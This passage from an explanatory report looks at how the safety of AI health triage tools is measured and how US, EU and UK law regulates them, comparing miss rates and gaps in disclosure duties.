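Reports of harm reveal very few errors. The Swedish researchers found 146 reports about triage advice from 11 years, although the national helpline's software had handled millions of cases. Sexton and colleagues linked calls to hospital records and found 1,725 possible cases of under-triage in 18 months, from only three English providers. The two counts use different standards, but the gap is very large. Reports of serious harm also leave out false alarms, so a developer who relied on them could not weigh false alarms against under-triage.

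In England, the NHS App will use AI to direct patients to GPs, pharmacies or emergency departments, and the tool should reach 200,000 people in its first year, according to *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026). Health leaders have questioned the evidence for the tool.

If 2% of those people need urgent care, there will be about 4,000 urgent cases. A system with GPT-5.5's miss rate would miss about 390 of them, and one with Gemini Pro's would miss about 1,490, so researchers could easily distinguish the two using linked records. The NHS would also need to contact a sample of people who never sought care, because hospital records can't show whether they were well or had been wrongly reassured.

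### What the law requires

Regulators mostly look at what a manufacturer says its software is for. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted from medical device rules some software that helps health professionals make decisions, but not software that gives patients the same kind of help. A company can still argue that its chatbot offers general information and isn't a medical device. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" fits that argument.

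How the European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 applies to software also depends on the software's intended purpose. Software meant to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from an independent body. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk and requires makers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions how accurate those systems are. It isn't obvious that a general-purpose chatbot used at home falls into the high-risk category.

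In Britain, manufacturers can register low-risk medical devices themselves. *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers*, which tested how well symptom checkers recognise heart attacks, reports that manufacturers had registered five of seven as Class I devices, the lowest risk category. All eight symptom checkers in the study carried disclaimers that they were not designed to provide medical diagnosis, advice or treatment, yet seven told users how urgently to seek care.

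As originally passed, neither these American and European laws nor Britain's 2002 device regulations require makers of consumer health chatbots to publish both the miss rate and the false alarm rate. Later amendments and guidance may have added other duties, and a regulator can ask for these figures when it reviews a device. A single accuracy figure would satisfy the wording of the AI Act, even though such a figure can reveal little, as the examples of GPT-5.5 and Gemini Pro show.

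A rule requiring companies to publish both rates would also have to specify the test. In the repeat of the ChatGPT Health study, changing only the answer format more than doubled the under-triage rate, so a company free to choose the format could publish the lower rate.
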